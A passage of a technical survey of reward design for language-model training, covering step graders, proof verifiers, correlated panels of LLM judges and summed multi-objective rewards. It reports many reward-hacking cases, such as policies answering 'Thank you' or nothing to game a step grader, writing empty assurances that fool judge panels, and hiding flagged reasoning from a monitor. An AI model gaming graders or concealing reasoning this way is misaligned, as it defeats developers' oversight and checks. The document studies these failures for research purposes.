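After training, Ye and colleagues had Claude audit the models' correct answers to test problems. It found flaws in 8% of answers from the model trained on answers alone and 6% from the PROF model. Claude was told to count skipped steps as flaws, and PROF-trained models write more steps, so part of this small difference may reflect more detailed writing. Ye and colleagues warn that such an audit can't replace careful human judgement.

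The fall from 26% to 8% under the answer checker alone is much larger than the further fall to 6%. The comparison is rough, because the first audit covered a different set of responses, but there is a simple reason to expect a large fall. Let $\alpha$ be the share of responses with valid reasoning, and suppose that valid reasoning always gives the right answer and invalid reasoning gives it with a small probability $\epsilon$. The expected reward is then

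$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \alpha + \epsilon(1-\alpha)$$

Ye and colleagues draw attention to the second term, the reward for lucky answers, but the total still rises with $\alpha$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, each extra 10 points of valid reasoning raises the expected reward by 9 points. Answer checking therefore favours valid reasoning where bad reasoning seldom succeeds, but does so much more weakly where guessing is easy.

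The step grader also detected flawed reasoning less reliably than the results might suggest. When PROF discarded the half of the right answers with the lowest step scores, it removed 65.88% of those with flawed reasoning, compared with the roughly 50% that discarding half at random would have removed. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning fell from 26% to about 18%.

### Using step scores as rewards, with limits

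PROF keeps step scores out of the reward. Other methods include them but restrict how they count. One of these, PURE, by Cheng and colleagues, changes how step scores become credit for each step. Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of all scores from that step onward. PURE instead gives the worst step's score to that step and every step before it, and gives later steps no credit. Here is the 16/64 response under both rules, if a sound step scores +1 and a bad one −1.

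| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots the sixes | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Cancels them | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Converts 1/4 to 0.25 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The sum rewards the start of an invalid derivation and does not penalise the invalid step. It also grows with the number of steps, so the policy can earn more reward by adding safe steps, even when they don't help. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, summing pushed the policy toward writing preliminary thoughts without solving the problem, and training collapsed by step 25.

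With the worst-step rule, training on step scores alone worked until about training step 270, when the policy began to exploit the grader in a different way. It answered problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Padding can't raise the minimum score, but a response with no mathematics has no bad step to lower it. The step grader reads from left to right, so it scores "Thank you" without information about whether a solution will follow.

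Supplying the right answers for a tenth of the training problems was enough to keep the policy on track. With this combination of step scores and answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for step scores alone and 48.3 for an answer checker on every problem. Most of the lead over the answer checker came from AMC 2023, which has just 40 questions. On the two other models, the combination beat the answer checker by 2.7 and 3.8 points.

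Rezaei Ravari and colleagues deal mainly with responses that have good steps but wrong answers. For each problem, their method, PROGRS, averages the step scores of the wrong responses and subtracts that average from each of those scores. Right responses keep their full step scores. The response that answered 3/4 had a score of 0.736, and the average for wrong responses was 0.643, so its bonus was only 0.093. Like HERO, PROGRS lets a learned grader rank the responses that the checker has rejected without raising their rewards as a group.

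On the benchmark MATH-500, a 1.5B model trained this way scored 74.9, compared with 68.4 for answers alone. Using the step scores directly in the reward, without the subtraction, gave 67.8, slightly worse than answers alone. At 7B, the method led on MATH-500 by 81.5 to 77.3 but trailed on AMC 2023 by 57.0 to 66.0.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the step grader only when every answer in a problem's group is wrong and GRPO would otherwise learn nothing from it. If the group has both right and wrong answers, the answer checker alone sets the rewards. Before training, every answer was wrong for about 42% of the problems in one common training set and 79% of those in a harder one. When step scores replaced the answer checker entirely, a 1.5B model got 31.2% on the school problems of the GSM8K benchmark. When the same kind of step reward was used only for the all-wrong groups,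 the model got 71.0%, about the same as with the answer checker alone.

The gains over the answer checker are much smaller. Agrawal and colleagues report an improvement of about 12% for their full method with a 7B model, but this is an average of relative gains. In percentage points, the gains on the six benchmarks ranged from 0 to 3.6 and averaged 1.6. The design also has a weakness, because the gate opens only on the hardest problems, and they found that step scores match correctness less well on harder problem sets.

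They tested for reward hacking on such problems with a held-out step grader. Responses from ungated training scored an average of 0.51 on the grader used in training but only 0.03 on the held-out one. For VeriGate the averages were 0.20 and 0.14, which suggests much less exploitation. But fewer than 2% of the answers were right in either case, so better step scores had not yet led to more solved problems.

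*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the step grader more influence, so that within each response a confident step grader outweighs the answer checker in both kinds of conflict. It puts the step scores on a standard scale, then shifts all the scores in a response by the answer checker's advantage. Suppose half the answers in a group are right, so that right answers get a shift of +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. A step that scores 0.9 becomes (0.9 − 0.5)/0.289 = +1.38 on the standard scale. In a wrong answer it ends at +0.88, so the policy still becomes more likely to write it. A step that scores 0.1 in a right answer ends at −0.88 and becomes less likely.

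This raised a 7B model's accuracy on MATH from 69.8 to 72.0. Plain addition of the average step score also raised it, to 71.0, which seems to contradict Ye and colleagues. Ding and colleagues trained on a smaller set of problems, stopped early and limited responses to 2,048 tokens, half of Ye and colleagues' limit, so the policy had less room for padding. Even with these limits, plain addition did worse on AIME 2024. Given between 8 and 128 attempts at each problem, the model trained with plain addition solved an average of 38.0% of them, compared with 53.3% for the model trained with the answer checker alone. A policy whose responses have become too alike would show this pattern. When Ding and colleagues used step scores alone, responses shrank to short, meaningless strings.

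The method also depends heavily on where one step ends and the next begins. Ding and colleagues cut responses where the policy was most uncertain about the next token. When they cut at random points instead, the 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 64.4% to 2.4%.

### Where adding step scores helped

The clearest evidence for adding the step score to the outcome reward comes from models that analyse data by writing and running code. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model on an equal mix of the outcome reward and the average step score. It scored 78.73% and 64.84% on the data analysis tests DABench and TableBench, beating the same model trained on outcomes alone. Adding step scores also kept entropy higher, the reverse of what Ye and colleagues saw. With outcomes alone, entropy fell to about 0.12 and the reward stopped rising after 200 training steps.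 With step scores added, entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept rising.

The step grader in this experiment, DataPRM, runs its own code on the data files, so it can notice when a script finishes without an error message but doesn't draw the zone it was supposed to add to a map. It gives half marks for mistakes that the model can correct after seeing an error, such as guessing a column name. The team also replaced the last step's score with the outcome reward whenever the two differed, which removes one possible conflict.

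Step graders built for maths did badly on the same kind of work. When choosing among 16 responses, a 72B maths grader was right 29.1% of the time, compared with 38.0% for a majority vote and 40.9% for DataPRM, which has 4B parameters. Equal weighting may therefore have worked because DataPRM could check its scores against the data. The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained for longer would learn to exploit the grader.

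Palandye and colleagues found a similar advantage in maths, on a very small scale. They trained a 0.5B model on GSM8K with a program that compares each step with a reference solution. Training on step scores alone gave 63.73% accuracy, and training on answers alone gave 53.75%. An equal mix gave 57.40%, but a mix with only 10% of the weight on steps gave 49.30%, worse than using no step scores. Step-only training gave higher accuracy than answer-only training, but in a sample of 45 problems, only 22% of its solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% for answer-only training. The step-only model earned credit for each matching calculation, and it wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves. A mix with 90% of the weight on steps had the highest validity, 60%, and 61.10% accuracy.

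### Proofs without an answer to check

All these methods need an answer checker for at least some problems. If the task is to prove a theorem, there is no final answer to compare with a reference. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, but a proof in ordinary mathematical prose can only be graded on its reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) add in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs, and often accept invalid ones when checking proofs.

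Shao and colleagues trained a grader, which they call a verifier, to match scores from mathematical experts. It reads a whole proof, lists its problems and gives it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor gaps or 0 if it is fundamentally wrong. The verifier could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons, so they trained a second grader, a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward for matching the experts by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with invented reasons earned nothing. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

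The policy had to write a proof and then grade it. Its reward was 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof, plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. Under this formula, admitting an error always earns more than hiding it, and fixing the error earns more still. If the proof scores 0 and the policy admits this with a sound analysis, it earns 0.24, but if it claims the proof is perfect, it earns 0. If the proof scores 0.5, an honest assessment brings the total to 0.62, while a claim of perfection brings it to at most 0.50.

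With no answer checker to correct it, the verifier had to improve along with the policy. Shao and colleagues ran it many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported problem. A proof received a low label if enough of the analyses giving it the lowest score held up, and a label of 1 if none of the reported problems did. At first, the researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to people, but in the last two rounds of training automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Human experts served as held-out graders for the final results. They found that the model had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. To get these results, the model generated and refined many proofs of each problem.

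Later graders have become stricter. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, describes a move toward proof verifiers with few false positives, and notes that trust in a learned verifier rests on testing alone, without any guarantee. The verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. If one reading catches a subtle flaw 30% of the time, at least one of eight independent readings catches it 94% of the time. But if each reading wrongly rejects 5% of sound proofs, the eight together reject about a third of them. This strictness can still be worthwhile in training, because false positives train the policy to write convincing bad proofs. Both figures assume that the readings err independently, but eight readings by the same model may all miss the same flaw.

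## Panels of similar judges that share the same errors

Eight readings of a proof by the same model can all miss the same flaw. Using a panel of different models helps, because one judge can catch what another misses, but it helps much less than you would expect from the number of judges. The panel still makes the errors that most of its judges share, and a policy can learn to exploit those too.

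### Three ways to combine a panel

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores $R_1,\dots,R_n$ of $n$ reward models into one reward:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{spread}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

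The third rule penalizes disagreement among the judges by subtracting the variance of their scores, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Here are the three rules applied to invented scores from five judges, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 6, 6, 7, 6, 5 | 6.0 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Trick that fools one judge | 4, 4, 4, 4, 16 | 6.4 | 4 | −5.1 |
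| Trick that fools all five | 9, 9, 10, 9, 8 | 9.0 | 8 | 8.8 |

When the judges' scores are averaged, one badly fooled judge is enough to rank the first trick above the good answer. The other two rules prevent this, but the second trick beats the good answer under all three.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation, with a larger reward model standing in for human raters. They trained five smaller reward models on its preferences, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of those preferences to imitate disagreement among people. When the panel picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, the minimum and the spread penalty kept the true score from falling as the number of responses grew, but the mean did not when the labels were noisy. In PPO training, the minimum and the spread penalty prevented the decline only with a small added penalty for drifting from the original model. With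 a single reward model, preventing it required a drift penalty twenty times larger, which reduced performance considerably.

The five reward models shared a starting model and training data, and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. So the simulation mostly tested whether a panel can cancel out errors caused by random variation in training. Fu and Xue (2026) made a similar comparison in *UMM-RM*, using four reward models that differed by seed. A single reward model merged from several specialised parts generally led to better responses than any of the three panel rules.

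### Errors that every member makes

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran a more demanding test at Google, using human preferences. They pretrained five language models with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare panels whose members differed from pretraining onward with panels whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

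The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often disagreed about which of many responses was best. Two reward models with different pretraining chose different summaries from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. When the largest reward models were used to select summaries, the selected summary beat the original model's on 85.3% of prompts with a single reward model, 87.3% with a panel whose members differed in fine-tuning, and 90% with a panel whose members differed in pretraining.

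The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of members. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was generally worse. (The minimum also has a technical problem. Reward models trained on comparisons learn only which response is better, so one may score a prompt's responses from 0 to 2 while another scores them from 5 to 7. The minimum then always comes from the first. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to training that pulls the scores toward zero.)

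Even the more varied panels failed in some ways. In the data for training a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training against the panel, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the judges scored factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less to get wrong.

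Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that panel members disagree usefully about borderline responses but can all be wrong in the same direction about responses far from their training data. Training pushes the policy toward those responses.

### Why nine judges can amount to two

A simple model separates the errors that averaging removes from those it leaves. Suppose judge $j$ gives a response the score

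$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $c$ is an error that all the judges share, and $u_j$ is the judge's own error. Averaging $n$ judges leaves $q$ and $c$ untouched and shrinks only the last term. If the errors are independent of each other and have variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_u^2$, the variance of the panel's error is

$$\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{n}$$

Let $\sigma^2 = \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_u^2$ be the error variance of one judge. The correlation between two judges' errors is then the shared fraction, $\rho = \sigma_c^2/\sigma^2$, and the panel's error variance becomes

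$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)$$

A panel of $m$ judges with fully independent errors would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the real panel is worth, or its effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9/4.52, or about 1.99, independent votes. As the number of judges $n$ grows, the result approaches $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, so no panel with this correlation can be equivalent to more than about 2.3 independent votes.

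Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven developers. The correlation was 0.44 on a test of choosing the better of two responses. On three tests of reasoning about short texts, where the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer, the nine models were equivalent to between 2.18 and 2.48 effective votes.

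In one of these tests, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On the other three tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. This comparison somewhat favors the single judge, because a developer without the right answers wouldn't know which judge was best. But more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when the weights were set using the right answers.

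Some items are hard for everyone, so even judges with nothing in common would share some errors. Kohli adjusted for this using the level of disagreement among the human raters, but most of the gap remained. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation slightly, from 0.39 to 0.46.

Choosing judges from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. In Kohli's panel, judges from the same developer were only slightly more alike than judges from different ones, and the most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to label product data, found a larger difference, with a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Its panel outperformed every individual judge but amounted to only 2.6 independent votes. The problem may grow as models improve, since *Great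 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on right-or-wrong errors. Replacing judges worked better than adding more. In panels of five or seven, replacing at most two members raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the errors more varied. The models removed were among the six most accurate individually and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd, but the change helped because the strong models had been duplicating each other.

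### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose five judges all give a response 9 out of 10. The response may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 4 and contain something that adds five points to every judge's score. The scores are identical either way, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this in general. Take any quantity $h$ that varies from response to response and averages zero. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

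$$q' = q + h, \qquad c' = c - h$$

Every score $r_j$ stays the same, and so does every statistic computed from the scores, including the judges' disagreement. But the true quality and the shared error have both changed. Separating the two requires outside evidence about quality or an assumption about how the errors behave.

In the simple model above, the expected variance among the judges' scores is $\frac{n-1}{n}\sigma_u^2$, which doesn't depend on $c$. The spread penalty therefore acts only on errors that averaging already reduces, and does nothing about the shared error, which averaging leaves in place.

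Afrin and Shihab also bound how much the panel's score overstates a response's quality when someone generates $K$ responses and keeps the one the panel scores highest. If the panel's error has variance $v$ and no unusually heavy tails, the overstatement is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, excluding any error that is the same for every response to the prompt. For 32 responses, the bound is 2.63 standard deviations of one judge's error with a single judge, 0.88 with nine independent judges, and 1.87 with nine judges whose errors are correlated at 0.44.

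In one experiment with five judges and 32 candidate answers to school maths problems, the full panel picked right answers slightly more often than single judges did. No weighting rule clearly beat the plain mean. The model writing the answers solved only 3% of problems, so small differences between rules would have been hard to detect.

The bound assumes that the responses come from a source whose errors stay within known limits. A policy keeps changing during training and can move toward responses on which the judges' shared error is larger.

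### Training against a panel

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K without giving the judge the right answers. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes". At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% even when the policy acted as its own judge, which almost matched the result of training with an answer checker.

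When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The policy had begun to repeat its final answer and write empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then used a panel of four judges: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but the same collapse followed. The policy found stock phrases that worked on most of the judges.

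The rule for combining the scores was not especially lenient. It averaged logarithms, so one judge's firm objection lowers the reward sharply. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given it about 0.31. An earlier argument for requiring two graders to agree was that a trick must then fool both, but the requirement offers little protection when the same trick works on both.

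Judges on a panel can also share a tendency to reject correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Lenient judges accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to abstain, so they also tried stricter thresholds.

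At the strictest threshold, the judges rejected many right answers about the capitals of former states. One judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being right for the Roman Republic, but rejected it because its threshold was 0.98. The 750 training questions included only twelve former-state capitals that the model could name, and a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of them. On new questions, the trained Qwen model refused to name 85% of the former-state capitals it could name before training, and the Llama model refused 95%. Both still answered most questions about present-day capitals.

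The panel was unlikely to correct this, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. When one judge rejected a right answer in that set of questions, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The models could still name the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" in models trained with single strict judges, Llama gave the right capital for 95% of the questions it had refused to answer.

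In maths, a policy can often recover from a wrongly rejected answer by writing the same answer another way. Here it could earn reward more easily by no longer answering that kind of question. The loss didn't show up in overall accuracy or the overall abstention rate, because models trained with equally strict random rejections abstained just as often, but on different questions.

### What disagreement is good for

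In Kohli's results for the sentence test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. If people had checked all 681, they would have found about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but they would have had to check more than two-thirds of the items. The other 29 errors were unanimous, which would almost never have happened if the nine judges had been independent.

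Disagreement is a reasonable way to choose cases for review, though not always an efficient one. Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples for labelling by disagreement worked no better than choosing at random. Reviewers also need to sample cases on which the judges agree. *BAITBENCH* (2026) used two models to decide whether AI agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled a small set of deliberately difficult runs. Where the two judges agreed on these, their verdict matched the human label in 18 of 23 cases. Judges that agree on most runs can therefore still make the same mistakes on hard ones, though this small sample is weak evidence about ordinary runs.

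The rate of disagreement also changes during training. As the policy learns to write responses that satisfy the whole panel, the judges will disagree about fewer of its bad responses, so fewer will be flagged.

### A grader of a different kind

The nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.44 are worth 1.99 independent votes, and a tenth judge of the same sort raises this only to 2.02. If the tenth judge is instead equally accurate but makes unrelated errors, the total rises to 2.40 when all ten scores get equal weight, and to 2.99 when the new judge's score gets a third of the total weight.

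Using a more accurate judge can also help. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that policies hacked more accurate judges less deeply across 12 pairings of judge and policy. With so few pairings, the strength of this relationship is very uncertain.

Once a grader's scores are part of the reward, however, the policy can learn that grader's errors too. Keeping the grader out of the reward preserves its value as a check. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with a search for a French speaker. If Alice asks people to translate a phrase, the first to succeed will probably speak French. If Bob instead puts the phrase on a poster and offers £1,000,000 for a translation, people will get ChatGPT to translate it before they reach him, so a correct answer is no longer evidence that someone speaks French. Similarly,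 penalizing a model for what a monitor flags in its written reasoning can teach the model to conceal it.

A held-out grader that resembles the training graders can give false reassurance. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data. PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking than the larger reward model did. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example from a system that was revised by changing its prompt rather than its weights. One change raised a judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% because the system had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of reported defects that were real did not change.

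Keeping a grader out of training doesn't make it accurate. In an example from the same Alignment Forum post, only 1% of models are aligned, and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass the test as a misaligned one, so a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A developer who tries hundreds of training runs and keeps the one that scores best on the held-out grader also selects for that grader's errors, though much more weakly than by training on it.

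A reply on the same forum, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are more useful in training than held in reserve. Rentschler and Roberts provide a good example. They again used the policy as its own judge, but showed the judge the true answer for just 1% of the training prompts, and accuracy declined only slightly during long training.

The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose a judge that is given the right answer assigns a wrong one a 0.001 probability of being correct. The reward is then −6.9, compared with about −0.01 for a right answer. Without the right answer, the judge might assign 0.99 to an empty assurance and 0.95 to an honest solution, a difference in reward of 0.04. Rentschler and Roberts did not divide by the standard deviation, so these differences kept their size, and one prompt with a known answer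 could outweigh more than a hundred prompts without one.

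## Accuracy, format and length rewards in one sum

Adding scores together can make training go wrong even when every grader is right about what it measures. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on maths problems with three rule-based rewards, each between 0 and 1. One was for a right answer, and one was for putting the reasoning and answer inside the required tags. The third, for length, gave full marks up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at 3,000, where generation stopped. The total reward was the unweighted sum of the three.

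Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The policy had learned to write wrong answers that were short and correctly tagged. No grader made an error for the policy to exploit, so this isn't reward hacking in the usual sense.

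Training on the sum of the three rewards lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three test sets from 55.92% to 37.53%, but raised the accuracy of a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, from 8.49% to 15.87%.

### Why the easy rewards win

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a hard problem, and the rewards are for accuracy, format and length in that order.

| Response | Number | Rewards | Total | Advantage of each |
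|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, finished in time | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | +1.61 |
| Short wrong guess | 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | +0.75 |
| Long attempt, cut off at the limit | 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.96 |

The guesses score above the group's average of 1.125, so training makes guessing more likely, even though one response in the group solved the problem. The three guesses also have a larger combined advantage (2.25) than the correct response.

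A short guess reliably earns a reward of 2, while a long attempt earns 3 if it reaches the right answer in time and 0 if it runs out of tokens. The long attempt therefore earns more on average only if it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time, which is unlikely on a hard problem.

Recovery is difficult because the policy needs right answers to learn from. If all eight responses are short, wrong guesses, their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing. If every problem were equally hard, 91% of groups of eight would contain a right answer at an accuracy of 0.258, but only 53% would at 0.090. Problems vary in difficulty, so both shares would be lower in practice. A policy that has stopped writing long attempts will also seldom be rewarded for one that works.

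### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trace part of the problem to the point at which GRPO normalizes. GRPO adds the rewards first and then divides by the standard deviation of the totals. Their method, developed at NVIDIA, normalizes each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

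Here $r_{k,j}$ is the score that grader $k$ gives response $j$, and $w_k$ is the grader's weight. A final step rescales the advantages across the batch of prompts, so adding graders doesn't make the updates larger.

Consider two responses and two pass-or-fail graders. If the first response fails both and the second passes one, the totals are (0, 1). If the second passes both, the totals are (0, 2). GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 in either case, so passing both earns no more credit than passing one. GDPO gives −1 and +1 in the first case and −2 and +2 in the second. (Liu and colleagues use a slightly different standard deviation, which turns 1 and 2 into 0.71 and 1.41.)

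GDPO also gives more credit for a success that is rare within the group. If the group of eight is treated as a whole batch, the right answer's advantage rises from +1.61 to +1.82, and the advantage of each guess falls from +0.75 to +0.64, which is still positive, so training still encourages the guesses.

GDPO also can't resolve a direct conflict between graders. If one response is right but too long and the other is short but wrong, the two graders' advantages are equal and opposite. With equal weights they cancel, and the policy learns nothing under either method. The same thing happens in one of the paper's examples, where three responses each have a total reward of 1. Their separate advantages aren't zero, but they add up to zero.

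The NVIDIA team first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model writes requests to outside programs in a fixed format. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5B model reached 32.81% accuracy with GDPO and 30.18% with GRPO. Its rate of correct formatting was 80.66% with GDPO and 76.33% with GRPO. The gains for a 3B model were smaller.

In maths, the models were rewarded for a right answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. GDPO had fewer over-length responses than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and higher accuracy in 10. On AIME, a set of competition problems, a 1.5B model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The other two models also finished below their starting accuracy on AIME. Under both methods, the 1.5B model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped.

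On coding problems, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points when the rewards were for passing tests and for length. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, models trained with GDPO wrote code with fewer bugs than those trained with GRPO but passed about as many tests. Adding the third reward lowered the GDPO models' pass rates on all four collections of problems.

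Other teams report mixed results. *GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that in tool-calling tests, GDPO was less accurate than GRPO on two of three models with two rewards, but more accurate on all three with three rewards. On science questions, Liang and colleagues found that GDPO scored 3.5 points higher than the plain sum on one model, 0.1 higher on another and 0.7 lower on the third. GDPO seems to help most where the plain sum does badly. In Yuan and colleagues' maths experiment, GDPO reached 52.54% accuracy, compared with 37.53% for GRPO, but was still less accurate than the untrained model. PPO reached 54.34% with the same fixed sum, so the collapse came from combining the sum with GRPO, not from the sum alone.

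### When a grader's scores are only noise

Normalizing each grader's scores separately puts them all on the same scale, whether or not the differences among a grader's scores mean anything. If two of four responses are right and a learned judge gives all four almost the same score for tone, normalization stretches the small differences in tone scores to the same scale as the difference between right and wrong.

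| Response | Accuracy | Tone | GRPO on the sum | GDPO, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.80 | +1.01 | +1.00 |
| B | 1 | 0.79 | +0.99 | −0.41 |
| C | 0 | 0.81 | −0.99 | +0.41 |
| D | 0 | 0.80 | −1.01 | −1.00 |

Under GDPO, a meaningless difference of 0.02 in tone scores makes a right answer less likely and a wrong one more likely. The difference has little effect under GRPO in this example, but GRPO would amplify it as much as GDPO does if all four answers were wrong.

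Implementations usually add a small constant, often 0.000001, to the denominator. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a guard against near-zero variance. In this example, the constant would change the tone advantages by about 0.0002, so it protects only against much smaller differences. Giving tone a low weight works better. GDPO applies weights after normalizing, so a weight of 0.1 on tone would make B's advantage +0.86.

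In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) tested small extra rewards on agents that carry out household tasks in a text simulation. Success earned 10 points, and the agent could earn up to about 0.1 more by correctly predicting what it would observe next. A program checked the predictions, so this grader was accurate too. But when every attempt in a group failed, only the small rewards differed, and GRPO scaled up those differences by dividing them by the group's standard deviation. The agent learned to stay in situations it could predict perfectly, and its success rate fell to 1.0%, compared with 49.5% without the extra reward. Cutting the extra reward's weight to a tenth made no difference, because the division cancels the weight.

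Wang then replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance. Success under GRPO fell to 23.4%, although the agent had nothing to exploit. With the prediction reward normalized separately and given a weight of 0.1, as in GDPO, success was 31.2% in one run and 42.2% in another. Separate normalization prevented the collapse, but the agent still did worse than with no extra reward.

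Success returned to 51.6% when Wang stopped dividing by the standard deviation. But when the NVIDIA team made the same change in tool calling, the rate of correct formatting was 0%. Their format reward was worth at most 1 point, while the accuracy reward ranged from −3 to 3, so the model probably needed the division to learn the format at all. Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies whichever reward still varies, which helps only if the developer wants the model to learn from that reward.

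*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards acts as an adaptive step size and can speed up learning, under certain assumptions. But *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the division amplifies noise. If the noise stays the same and the standard deviation halves, the minimum error in the estimated update quadruples. *DVAO* (2026) tries to correct for this by giving more weight to rewards that vary more. That would help with the tone judge, but not with a noisy grader whose scores vary widely.

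### Larger weights and gates

Yuan and colleagues tried to protect accuracy by giving it a larger fixed weight, 1.5 against 0.75 each for format and length. Accuracy reached 45.92%, better than with equal weights but still 10 points below the untrained model. With these weights, a short wrong guess earns 1.5 and a right answer earns 3, so a long attempt is worth making only if it succeeds more than half the time, which is still too much to expect on hard problems.

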